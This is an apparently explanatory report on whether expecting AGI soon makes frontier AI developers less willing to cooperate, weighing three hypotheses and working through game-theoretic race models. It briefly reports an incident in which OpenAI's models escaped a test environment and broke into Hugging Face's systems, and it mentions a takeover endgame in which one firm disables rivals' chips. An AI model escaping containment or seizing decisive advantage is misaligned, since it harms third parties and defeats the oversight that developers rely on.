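# Does believing AGI is near make AI developers less willing to cooperate?

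## The developers and the ways they can cooperate

Frontier developers, also called labs in the industry, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. They compete for customers, researchers and computing power, but they also warn each other about attacks, and some own shares in their rivals. Several of their leaders say artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically valuable work, is close or already here.

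Observers disagree about how believing AGI is near affects cooperation between AI developers. Some think it ends cooperation, because a company that expects the race to end decisively has strong reason to stop sharing and to act against its rivals. Others think the companies are competing for revenue, capital and market share, as companies usually do, and that beliefs about AGI matter little. A more hopeful view is that developers who think AGI is near will come to fear the same disaster and will find it easier to work together.

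### Who the developers are

Until recently, the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google dominated the market for the most capable models, according to *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026). Pejic considers Meta and SpaceX minor players in this market and notes that Microsoft and Amazon mostly work with other companies' models.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, now raises money on the stock market. Its initial public offering (IPO, a company's first sale of shares to the public) and an accompanying private share sale raised about $119.5 billion in November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, still depends on private investors. Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon and about two dozen others invested $122 billion in March 2026. OpenAI reportedly raised another $11 billion in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and plans to go public in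 2027 (Deutscher, 2026). Pejic puts third-quarter revenue at $17 billion for Anthropic and $10 billion for OpenAI, with far heavier losses at OpenAI.

Google and Meta can pay for AI with income from their older businesses. In the third quarter of 2026, Google's parent company, Alphabet, took in about $63.4 billion from search and related services, and Meta took in about $63.1 billion from advertising (EconoTimes, *Meta Ad Revenue Growth Outpaces Alphabet's Google Search & Other at 26%*, 2026). But Alphabet's profit fell by a third that quarter while its AI spending rose sharply (Cinco Días, *Alphabet reduce su beneficio un 33% en el tercer trimestre*, 2026). SpaceX, which absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI and makes the Grok models, has public shareholders, income from its Starlink satellite internet service and a growing business in leased computing capacity.

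The best-known Chinese developers include DeepSeek, which grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, and Alibaba, which funds its Qwen models from its commerce and cloud businesses. Both have released open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This puts pressure on the prices American developers charge. CBINEWS's *Alphabet再上调AI基建支出，股价盘后下跌* (2026) reports that Google faces growing competition from Chinese open models as its customers try to control their costs.

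These companies do a lot of business with each other. Google and Microsoft were among the buyers in Anthropic's private share sale. Google agreed to rent AI chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month, according to CBINEWS, and *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) lists Anthropic as another tenant. Such deals are evidence that rivals will trade at a price, but they are little evidence of whether a company would give something up for safety, which is what most people mean when they ask whether AI developers cooperate.

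### How close they say AGI is

The best-known definition of AGI comes from OpenAI's charter, which describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Franzen 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). This definition doesn't specify which jobs count, how reliable the system must be, or whether it has to do the work in practice or only in tests. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers the term "Powerful AI" and describes it as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", which sounds like a higher bar than doing most jobs well.

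The loose definition of AGI once mattered legally, because OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft made declaring AGI a contractual trigger. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in September 2026 that the trigger no longer applied and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) takes this as a sign that AGI has become a marketing term.

Recursive self-improvement, which people often conflate with AGI, means AI systems doing a growing share of the research that produces their successors. It matters for rivalry because the company with the best model also has the best help in building the next one, which could turn a small lead into a large one. Some of this has begun. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it described the model as its first whose training other models had a significant role in supervising (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI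 says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Days later, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern" (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*).

Statements about timing come from the top of these companies, and they are short-dated.

- In January 2026 Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, wrote that AI might be only one to two years from the point where one generation of models builds the next without human help.
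- Later in the year Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, expected Powerful AI if scaling laws held for another year or two. Scaling laws are the observed regularities by which models improve as developers train them with more computing power.
- On 3 September 2026 Brockman told reporters of a personal belief that OpenAI had already reached AGI, and left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

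Amodei and Brockman disagree less than "one or two years away" and "already here" suggest, because they apply different standards for AGI. A bigger problem is that both lead companies that raise money on such expectations, and Brockman was speaking at a product launch. Public statements are therefore weak evidence of what executives privately believe, which makes it harder to test whether belief in AGI changes a company's behaviour.

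Racing means developing AI as fast as possible, and accepting more risk, to avoid being overtaken. A company that cuts its prices or hires away a rival's engineers is competing hard, but it is racing only if it also skips tests, weakens safeguards or trains a model it does not know how to control. Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI lab Google DeepMind, has warned that "race conditions" can drive reckless decisions, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*.

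Pacing means deliberately slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei asked for this and added that progress would still seem fast. A full pause would stop the training of more capable models.

### Five things people call cooperation

"Cooperation" covers at least five activities, which cost a company very different amounts. The list below runs roughly from cheap to expensive.

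1. Sharing security and misuse information. A developer tells others about an attack on its systems or a new way in which criminals use its models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, announced an agreement among its members for this purpose in 2025. The cost is some staff time and occasional embarrassment.
2. Testing each other's models. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's released models and published what they found. A company that agrees to this lets a competitor look for its faults and talk about them in public.
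3. Publishing safety research. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind jointly published a method for training AI systems from human judgements of their behaviour. Rivals get such work free, and it can be worth more than it first appears: descendants of that method later helped to turn raw language models into usable products such as ChatGPT.
4. Publishing capability research. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind most current language models, in a 2017 paper, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Here the publisher gives competitors the means to make a better product.
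5. Holding back development together. Several companies agree to delay or limit more capable models. The example is so far a proposal, Amodei's call for pacing, to which Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk both responded favourably, as Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes.

This order is approximate. A bad result in a joint test could hurt a company more than publishing a minor safety paper would. Publishing capability research also has benefits. Researchers like to work where they can publish, and a company that is behind may gain users by giving away its methods or models. The leader has more to lose by publishing the same research.

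### Why a company can do the cheap things and refuse the expensive one

A developer's willingness to share information depends largely on what a rival can do with it. A warning about stolen passwords doesn't make a rival's model more capable, so the company that sends it keeps any lead it has. The sender may also benefit, because an accident at one developer can bring suspicion on all of them. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Fried reports that worries about the pace of AI in general grew louder afterwards. A developer that fears this kind of spillover has a selfish reason to help its rivals with security, even while competing with them for customers.

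A company also keeps control over most of these activities. It can take part in one round of joint testing and decline the next. It can choose which papers to publish and wait until a result has lost its commercial value, though it cannot take back a paper once it is published. Holding back development is a different kind of commitment because the company gives up more the longer it holds back.

Pejic puts revenue growth at both Anthropic and OpenAI at roughly 50 percent a quarter. If all of Anthropic's growth came from releasing better models, which is an extreme assumption, a standstill of one quarter would leave its revenue at $17 billion instead of $25.5 billion, a loss of $8.5 billion in the following quarter alone. The true loss is probably lower, since some growth comes from customers still adopting existing models. But no joint testing programme costs anything close to that.

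Existing spending commitments make restraint even harder. Deutscher cites a July report that OpenAI had more than $665 billion of commitments for chips and data centres. A company with bills that large needs its revenue to keep rising, and it would still owe the money during a delay. In Pejic's account, developers can turn money almost directly into better models, so one that loses customers during a delay may find it harder to raise the money it needs to catch up.

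Some kinds of cooperation depend more than others on what other developers do. A security warning helps those who receive it even if nobody sends one back. A company that slows down alone takes on all the disadvantages of the delay, while the danger from other companies' models remains. Anthropic built this concern into its safety policy in 2026. According to Axios, the revised policy says the company would delay development as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Under that wording, Anthropic would no longer be committed to waiting if it believed the race was close.

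An agreement could in principle solve this, since a delay that binds every company would leave their order roughly unchanged. But the companies would need a way to check compliance, and outsiders cannot see a training run inside a private data centre as easily as a finished product. A company that suspects its rivals of cheating has a reason to cheat too. Competition law is another obstacle, because authorities tend to scrutinise competitors who agree to limit what they make.

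A refusal to slow down does not by itself show hostility or a lack of concern. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend. Curi and colleagues describe a growing number of executives and researchers in a similar position, who believe they cannot safely slow the race on their own and ask governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on the whole field. It is unclear whether they would accept that restraint when it came. A company could sincerely want a joint slowdown and still refuse to slow down alone, but a company that wanted neither could use the same words.

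The question of whether "the labs" cooperate therefore has no single answer. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic were testing each other's models while competing for the same customers, and they had no agreement to slow down. A change in beliefs about AGI might also affect the five activities differently, so a decline in one would not show that all of them had declined. A company that came to expect AGI within two years might stop publishing its training methods, keep sharing security warnings, and become more interested in a joint slowdown.

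This report is about cooperation between companies, so it covers rivalry between states, above all between the United States and China, only where a company cites that rivalry as a reason for its own conduct. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, was making a government's argument when he said in September 2026 that America could not pause because China would not. Amodei gave a company's version in an essay the same month, writing that declining to build the technology might simply place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". His argument is relevant here because a developer can use it to justify continuing regardless of what its domestic rivals offer to do.

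## Three explanations of the rivalry and what each predicts

The nearness hypothesis is that expecting AGI soon makes developers rivals. The commercial hypothesis is that ordinary business motives cause the rivalry, and the shared-danger hypothesis is that a common fear makes cooperation easier.

### The nearness hypothesis

On 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. That afternoon, Altman published a blog post about the attack and why the people who run AI companies fight so much. PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it* quotes his explanation for the industry's "Shakespearean drama": "Once you see AGI you can't unsee it." He compared the effect to the ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, which corrupts most people who touch it. He attributed the corruption more to the ambition to be "the one to control AGI" than to the technology itself.

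The post also covers quarrels inside OpenAI. In the excerpts in TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to 'Incendiary' New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*, Altman recalled refusing Musk "unilateral control" of the company and wrote that he had known the stakes would amplify disagreements between well-meaning people. This explanation is convenient for Altman. The New Yorker had just published a critical profile about whether the public can trust him, and with the ring comparison he attributes years of conflict to the stakes instead of anyone's conduct. The post is a clear statement of the hypothesis by someone close to the events, but weak evidence for it.

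Altman did not explain how seeing AGI changes what a company does. There are at least three ways it could.

One explanation is that the end of the race would also end developers' dealings with each other. Companies that expect to deal with each other for years have a reason to keep agreements, since breaking one loses them the benefits of later cooperation. Suppose breaking an agreement brings a developer $1 billion at once and costs it $200 million in every quarter afterwards. Keeping the agreement is more profitable if more than five quarters remain. A developer that expects the race to end in a year would lose only $800 million by breaking it, and so would come out $200 million ahead. This explanation doesn't require ill will or an enormous prize, but it does require developers to believe that rivals will be unable to retaliate after the race ends, which is a stronger belief than that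 AGI is near. A developer that expects several companies to reach AGI within months of each other and go on competing would still have a reason to keep agreements.

A large enough prize can have a similar effect even if the race has years to run. The winner might gain a decisive advantage, a lead so large that rivals can no longer catch up or resist. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports that Altman told employees in October 2026 about a path on which a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips that rivals need to train their models. He was describing proposals that people in the industry had discussed, not a plan to carry one out. But an executive who takes such an outcome seriously will value small leads very highly. A safety delay that lowers the chance of winning by one percentage point costs $1 billion in expectation if winning is worth $100 billion,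 and $100 billion if winning is worth $10 trillion.

Leaders may also distrust each other with AGI, which the economist Tyler Cowen thinks matters most. *The correct model of AI CEO behavior* (Cowen, 2026) draws on a forthcoming book by the journalist Kevin Roose, in which Amodei, Altman and Musk each believe that very powerful AI would be unsafe in the others' hands. In Cowen's view, they worry about safety but worry more about someone else getting there first. He finds it "too cynical" to attribute their rivalry to money, because each of them already has plenty. He takes their professed altruism as sincere and argues that it makes them compete harder, since a leader who believes his own company would serve the world best has a moral reason to win as well as a selfish one.

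Cowen's point about personal wealth counts against greed as a motive, but executives who want control of AGI still face commercial pressure because they need customers and investors to pay for the computing power. Cowen seems comfortable with this. He describes the rivalry as "standard competition" with much higher stakes, and hopes that all the main companies will roughly tie for first. His account therefore combines the motives of the nearness hypothesis with a fairly ordinary market.

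The distrust may also be older than the expectation that AGI is close. Murgia (2026) argues in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?* that the deep split between OpenAI and Anthropic led to the race towards more powerful models. If so, a quarrel between former colleagues came first, and the approach of AGI made it more dangerous. Unlike the other two mechanisms, distrust is selective. A leader might cooperate readily with a rival he considers responsible, but a last round or a huge prize would tempt him to break an agreement with anyone.

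Altman's own remedy, quoted in The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026), was "for no one to have the ring". He wanted companies to share the technology broadly and democratic governments to stay in control. OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* repeated the idea in September, calling for a balance in which "no single actor, or small set of actors, can dominate the rest". A company can sincerely fear domination and still try to stay ahead to prevent it. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* points out that Altman's April statement of principles contrasts power held by a few companies with power held by the people, and omits the possibility of many competing providers. OpenAI could remain a central supplier under that scheme. By 30 November Altman and Brockman had changed the emphasis, writing in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that competition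 "helps prevent a concentration of power".

### The commercial hypothesis

Even if nobody at these companies expected AGI, they would still have spent billions of dollars on models that customers can quickly abandon. The writer and technology critic Cory Doctorow bases his explanation of the rivalry on this. In *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, Doctorow (2026) reports that he asked makers of AI gadgets at a trade show what they would do if their chatbot provider raised its prices, and they all said they could switch to another with a click. He adds that scores of OpenAI's best customers moved to Anthropic almost overnight after a major update to Claude.

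Doctorow compares training a model to building a railway when a competitor is about to lay a faster line beside it. The owner never runs trains at a profit because it has to start laying new track at once. He calls this a Red Queen's race, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. The companies could escape by agreeing to stop competing, but antitrust law forbids that. A pact among American companies would also leave the market to Chinese open-weight models, which Doctorow estimates are only four months behind. He suggests that talk of dangerous superintelligence offers a way round both obstacles, since a frightened government might permit the pact and keep the Chinese models out.

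Doctorow also argues that AI companies lose money on every new customer and may never become profitable. Karpf credits Anthropic with two profitable quarters in a row, although Doctorow objects that such claims rest on unusual accounting. Doctorow's account of the rivalry doesn't depend on these losses, because low switching costs would push profitable companies to keep training new models too.

Karpf's own version is easier to defend because it accepts that Amodei's fears are genuine. He describes a race for market share and investors' money, in which sincere concern "takes a back seat" whenever it conflicts with commercial ambition. Karpf wrote in September 2026 that Amodei is "not worried enough to delay going public." While Amodei was calling for slower progress, Anthropic was advertising a potential market of $30 trillion and preparing to sell shares.

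Huamani and Chan (2026) report in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that OpenAI put off its public offering beyond 2026 and gave its continuing safety efforts as the reason. But OpenAI had slower sales and far heavier losses than Anthropic at the time, and a company in that position may prefer to wait anyway, so the delay may have been less of a commercial sacrifice than it looks.

Some of the best evidence for the commercial hypothesis comes from financial reporting. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* describes an April 2026 memo to staff in which OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, accused Anthropic of inflating its annualised revenue by $8 billion and mocked it for failing to buy enough computing power. The latest reported figures were $30 billion for Anthropic and $25 billion for OpenAI, so subtracting $8 billion would put OpenAI back in front. Anthropic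 counts money it later passes to its cloud partners, while OpenAI leaves out Microsoft's share. Accounting standards allow both methods. Both companies hoped to sell shares, which is enough to explain an argument over which was bigger without any belief about AGI.

But Dresser also wrote that Anthropic's story rests on "the idea that a small group of elites should control AI". This is close to what Cowen says the leaders believe about each other. It could be a real conviction or a line that appeals to customers who dislike Anthropic's restrictions. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, complained that the caricature encouraged tribalism "at a time when safety cooperation is urgently needed".

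The commercial hypothesis predicts that companies will cooperate when doing so raises profits, and a joint limit on new models might raise them by sparing every company the cost of the next one. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive, makes a similar charge in Information Age's *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says* (2026). Other observers assume the same motives but expect no deal. Hoffman (2026), in *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*, thinks cutthroat competition comes naturally to technology executives and notes that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wants no part in any such arrangement. An agreement to slow down would therefore count against the commercial hypothesis only if it cost its members money.

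The fullest reply to the suspicion that the warnings are a sales pitch is *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2026). Alexander points out that researchers outside the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent. Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and said on a podcast in 2017 that he hoped to make AI organisations cooperate. This is strong evidence that the fear is real, and it weakens the part of Doctorow's argument that treats the warnings as a route to a cartel. It weakens Karpf's argument much less, because Karpf never doubted Amodei's sincerity, and a sincere person can still let quarterly revenue decide what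 the company does.

### The shared-danger hypothesis

If a model escapes its developer's control or helps someone build a weapon, the harm will reach far beyond that developer's customers, and even the company about to win the race would suffer. While such a disaster seems decades away, executives can doubt that it is real or leave it to their successors. Once they expect it within two years, they expect to live through it themselves. By then they also know which few companies could cause it, so fewer parties have to agree.

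Some company documents fit this reasoning. In *Our principles*, from April 2026, OpenAI anticipates periods of working with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. In July, Hassabis, Altman and Amodei each published a plan for regulating frontier AI. Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, found that all three supported independent testing and a US-led body but disagreed about Washington's role in it. The three men had also signed a statement in 2023 that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, but their agreement about the danger did not prevent some of the fiercest competition between their companies, which came afterward.

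Hassabis is the best-known holder of something like this view. Axios reports that he has repeatedly argued that global cooperation becomes more essential as the world gets closer to superhuman AI. But the hypothesis is about how likely companies are to cooperate, which can fall even as the need for cooperation grows. A joint delay might lower the risk for everyone, while each company would still gain by carrying on as the others waited. As AGI gets closer, both the delay and cheating on it become more valuable. Hassabis himself left open whether cooperation would happen. In early 2025 he said it would require everybody to come together, "hopefully, in time". A year later, Axios judged that the trend was in the opposite direction.

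Hassabis has since proposed a US-led standards body to get AI companies to cooperate. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The body would examine frontier models before release and could slow the whole industry if necessary. There would be less need for it if fear alone were enough to bring the companies together. Hassabis therefore seems to hold a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which the nearness of AGI creates a demand for cooperation but someone still has to organise it.

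Leaders' willingness to cooperate depends largely on what they fear. A leader who fears the technology regardless of who builds it has a reason to want every company to slow down, including his own, while one who mainly fears a careless or power-hungry rival has a reason to try to win. In an August 2026 interview, Altman worried that AI might escape human control, and also that fear of this could help a handful of companies or people take control of AI (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*). Someone who thinks this way may see a rival's call for joint caution as an attempt to take over.

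### Why belief and money are hard to separate

It is hard to compare the hypotheses by checking whether developers become more hostile as their leaders come to expect AGI sooner, because expecting AGI also raises valuations and investment. Investors who think AI will soon do most paid work will pay more for a share of the companies that build it. In the "ring of power" post, Altman also predicted that demand for AI would be "essentially uncapped". Kowatek's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman admits that AI's benefits may not be widely distributed* relays the claim that a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI once defined AGI as systems able to generate $100 billion in profits.

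Fear of AI has much the same effect as enthusiasm for it. Merchant (2026), in *The AI extinction narrative is winning out*, argues that the story of a superintelligence that might kill everyone leaves OpenAI and Anthropic "poised for maximal profit". People who believe the story also seem to expect AI companies to profit. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, writes that people worried about AI risk have mostly given him optimistic investment advice, and that he did well from tips like "buy Nvidia".

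Money affects belief as well. A company with more capital can train larger models, and good results may convince its leaders that AGI is closer than they had thought. A company that needs capital also has a reason to express more confidence than it has. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI restructured to raise money on a larger scale, and The Star's *Altman touts trillion-dollar AI vision as OpenAI restructures to chase scale* (2025) reports that Altman was promoting a trillion-dollar vision at the same time.

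A successful training run might convince a chief executive that AGI is two years away instead of five, and the news might get out and raise the company's valuation by a third. If the company stopped publishing its training methods a month later, the timing would fit both the nearness hypothesis, because the forecast had changed, and the commercial hypothesis, because the company now had a larger business to protect.

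Comparing companies with similar finances would help only in part, because belief in AGI may itself create financial pressure. It can attract investors whose money pays for data centres, and the bills for those data centres can make a delay unaffordable. The immediate pressure is then commercial, but it would not exist if nobody had believed in AGI. A study that compared only equally indebted companies would miss this effect.

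The leaders' own statements don't settle the matter either. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (September 2026), Altman said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves. Karpf and Doctorow would reply that a company under business pressure can be expected to say this. Motives are hard to separate even in private remarks. In 2017 Page Hedley, then OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser, proposed a coalition of AI labs to avoid a catastrophic arms race. Hedley told the New Yorker, in a passage that Alexander quotes, that Brockman kept returning to two questions: "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" It is unclear from this whether Brockman wanted money in order to win or the other way around.

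### Seven observations that could separate them

Better evidence comes from situations in which belief and money give a company reasons to act differently, or in which acting on a shared fear would require it to give something up. The table shows what each hypothesis predicts.

| Observation | Nearness | Commercial | Shared danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| What hostile acts follow in time | Signs that AGI is closer | Funding rounds, share sales, lost customers | Hostile acts become rarer as AGI seems closer |
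| Whether developers withhold models they could sell | Yes, to use them for building successors | Rarely, and only if a release would cost more than it earns | Yes, until they are safe, with warnings to rivals |
| Which research they stop sharing | Methods that speed up AI research, even without a product | Methods that improve products | Dangerous methods only; safety research spreads more freely |
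| How developers without products behave | As secretive and hostile as the rest | Less hostile, except over staff and investors | Especially willing to cooperate |
| What happens after a serious incident | A brief halt at most, then more racing | Repairs to reputation, and rules that suit the company | Lasting joint limits that cost money |
| Compute spending when leaders call for restraint | Keeps rising | Follows demand and available capital | Falls, or shifts from training to safety |
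| What happens in a market downturn | Racing continues as far as cash allows | Spending falls; price wars and mergers follow | Safety cooperation survives, and slowing down gets easier |

Timing is the easiest of these to study, since the dates of lawsuits, price cuts, share sales and model releases are usually public. The nearness explanation would gain support if companies became more hostile to each other after jumps in capability even when nobody was raising money, but such periods are rare. Platformer reported the Dresser memo a week after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an unsettling ability to find flaws in old software, but both companies were also considering share sales at the time, so either could be read as the trigger.

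Withholding a finished model costs revenue, so commercial motives don't easily explain it. Nearness and shared danger both predict it, but what the company does with the model in the meantime helps to distinguish them. Using it to train a successor fits nearness, while giving outside testers access and telling rivals about its dangers fits shared danger. However, a company may say a model is too dangerous to release when it lacks the computing power to serve it to millions of customers. Companies also have a publicity motive for calling a model dangerous. Alexander summarises the cynics' argument that an AI able to kill everyone must surely be able to handle office work.

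A developer worried about losing the race would hide research early if it helped to build the next model, even if no customer would pay for it. One worried about sales would have little reason to, so how companies treat such research helps to tell the two motives apart. But most advances in training improve both the current product and its successor. Companies may also stop publishing to keep methods from criminals or foreign governments, and papers often appear long after a company has decided to allow them, which makes it harder to date a change in policy.

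Studying a developer with nothing to sell is the closest we can get to an experiment that removes the commercial motive. If such a developer keeps its methods as secret as OpenAI does and rejects joint safety work, fear of losing customers cannot be the reason. But it still competes for researchers and investors, and those investors may expect an enormous return later. People who found a company without a product also tend to believe firmly in AGI, so a difference in conduct might be due to the founders rather than the lack of a product. There are also very few such companies, so one unusual founder could determine the result.

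A serious incident makes the danger visible to everyone at once, so under the shared-danger hypothesis it should lead to costly joint measures that outlast the news coverage. But companies that back strict rules soon after an attack may be acting out of fear of another one, or they may be following an existing plan to get rules that favour them. *The Clause That Can't Fire* (Herbst, 2026) relays an Axios report that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are planning for a public revolt after a catastrophic AI event, most likely a cyberattack. The executives reportedly believe that no regulation can pass now, and want to influence the rules that leaders will turn to afterwards. OpenAI replied that its exercises cover a range of scenarios and that it regards none as inevitable.

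Cowen calls spending on compute "the real variable to watch" because, unlike public statements, it costs real money. He observed in September 2026 that the race to invest was continuing and even intensifying amid talk of a pause. This counts against a strong version of the shared-danger hypothesis. It doesn't help decide between the other two, since a company would keep buying chips whether it wanted to reach AGI first or to serve more customers. Spending can also mislead because companies order chips and data centres years in advance. A company that had decided to slow down would keep paying for earlier orders for some time, and might use the new chips for existing products or safety tests. The share of compute used to train more capable models would be a better measure, but companies rarely publish it.

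A market downturn would be the most direct test of whether belief in near AGI or money drives the rivalry, provided that the belief survived. Executives who expected the race to end decisively would protect their largest training runs and cut almost everything else, while executives who cared mainly about returns would cut the training runs too. What a company kept would be better evidence than how much it cut, because even a committed believer cannot spend money that investors refuse to provide. The test would work better if the downturn began outside the industry, for instance after a sharp rise in interest rates, because leaders would then have no new reason to change their minds about AGI. If markets fell because new models had disappointed everyone, leaders would probably push back their AGI forecasts at the same time, making the effects of belief and money hard to separate.

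## Models in which a near and decisive prize ends cooperation

Game theorists use the repeated prisoner's dilemma to study the fear of a last round. In each period, two developers choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns more that period by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn less if both defect than if both cooperate. Only the prospect of later losses keeps them cooperating, as in the earlier example of a developer tempted by $1 billion.

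### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. If both developers cooperate, for instance by keeping to a joint safety delay, each earns 3 per period. If both defect, each earns 1. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing. The discount factor is 0.9, so a payoff next period is worth 90 percent of the same payoff now.

If the race has not already ended, it ends in each period with probability h, the hazard rate. A payoff one period away is worth d = 0.9 × (1 − h) of its face value, because it is delayed and uncertain. Each developer cooperates until the other defects, and then defects for good.

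A developer that defects gains 5 − 3 = 2 immediately but loses 3 − 1 = 2 in every later period. Those later losses have a present value of 2d/(1 − d). Cooperation is an equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by changing only its own strategy, as long as this value is at least as large as the immediate gain. That requires d to be at least 0.5, so h can be as high as 1 − 0.5/0.9, or about 44 percent. Developers could expect the race to last little more than two periods and still keep their agreement.

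Suppose the winner receives a prize of 100 when the race ends. If both developers have behaved alike, each has an even chance of winning, so the prize is worth 50 to each in expectation. A lone defector is certain to win if the race ends in the period when it defects, which adds 50h to the gain from defecting. The later loss stays the same, because both developers defect from then on and their chances are even again.

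- At h = 11 percent, d is 0.801. The gain is 2 + 5.5 = 7.5 and the later loss is 1.602/0.199 = 8.05, so cooperation holds.
- At h = 12 percent, d is 0.792. The gain is 2 + 6 = 8 and the later loss is 1.584/0.208 = 7.62, so cooperation fails.

| Chance that the race ends each period | Expected length in periods | Gain from defecting, no prize | Gain from defecting, prize of 100 | Later loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
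| 1% | 100 | 2 | 2.5 | 16.35 |
| 5% | 20 | 2 | 4.5 | 11.79 |
| 11% | 9.1 | 2 | 7.5 | 8.05 |
| 12% | 8.3 | 2 | 8 | 7.62 |
| 44% | 2.3 | 2 | 24 | 2.03 |
| 45% | 2.2 | 2 | 24.5 | 1.96 |

A nearer finish reduces the later loss from defecting and, if there is a prize, also increases the gain. The size of the prize matters a lot. With a prize of 1,000, cooperation fails at a hazard rate of about 2.5 percent, when the expected finish is still 40 periods away.

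The length of a period depends on how quickly a rival can notice a breach and respond. If that takes three months, cooperation in the example breaks down when developers expect the finish in a little over two years. If rivals could detect a breach within a week, a defector would have a much shorter time in the lead alone, and the same expected finish date would do less to undermine cooperation.

Developers may also disagree about h. One that puts it at 20 percent would gain 12 by defecting and lose only 5.14 later, so it would defect even if its rival thought 5 percent was right. A rival that knew this would have no reason to cooperate either. An agreement therefore holds only if the developer with the higher estimate of h still does better by cooperating. Even below the threshold, cooperation is possible but not guaranteed, because two developers who each expect the other to defect will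 both defect at any value of h.

### Trading safety for speed

In the example a developer either keeps an agreement or breaks it, whereas *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models developers who choose how much safety to give up. In the paper, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, equally likely to be any number between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

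A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity. A team with no enmity does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose all teams have chosen the same s and one team lowers it by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, because the rival's AI would have worked with probability s, and the team would then have lost e. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en). If μ is at least en, capability matters so much compared with corner-cutting that every team chooses complete safety.

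Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
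| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Greater enmity between teams always increases the danger. Adding teams usually does too, but if skill matters enough and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams reduces the danger because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took risks.

Surprisingly, information about capabilities can increase the danger, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble. When all capabilities are public, the leader causes the danger by cutting safety just enough to keep the second-place team from catching up. The leader's safety level is its lead divided by the level of enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1. With full enmity (a value of 1) and a lead of 0.2, the leader accepts an 80 percent chance of disaster.

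When enmity and μ are both low, public knowledge of each team's capability can be safer than private knowledge. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can also get in the way of building trust, an effect their equations leave out. They suggest lowering enmity by sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. Joint testing by AI companies could build trust, but it could also show each company how close the other is to AGI. The tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran in 2025 probably revealed little about this, because they covered models already on sale.

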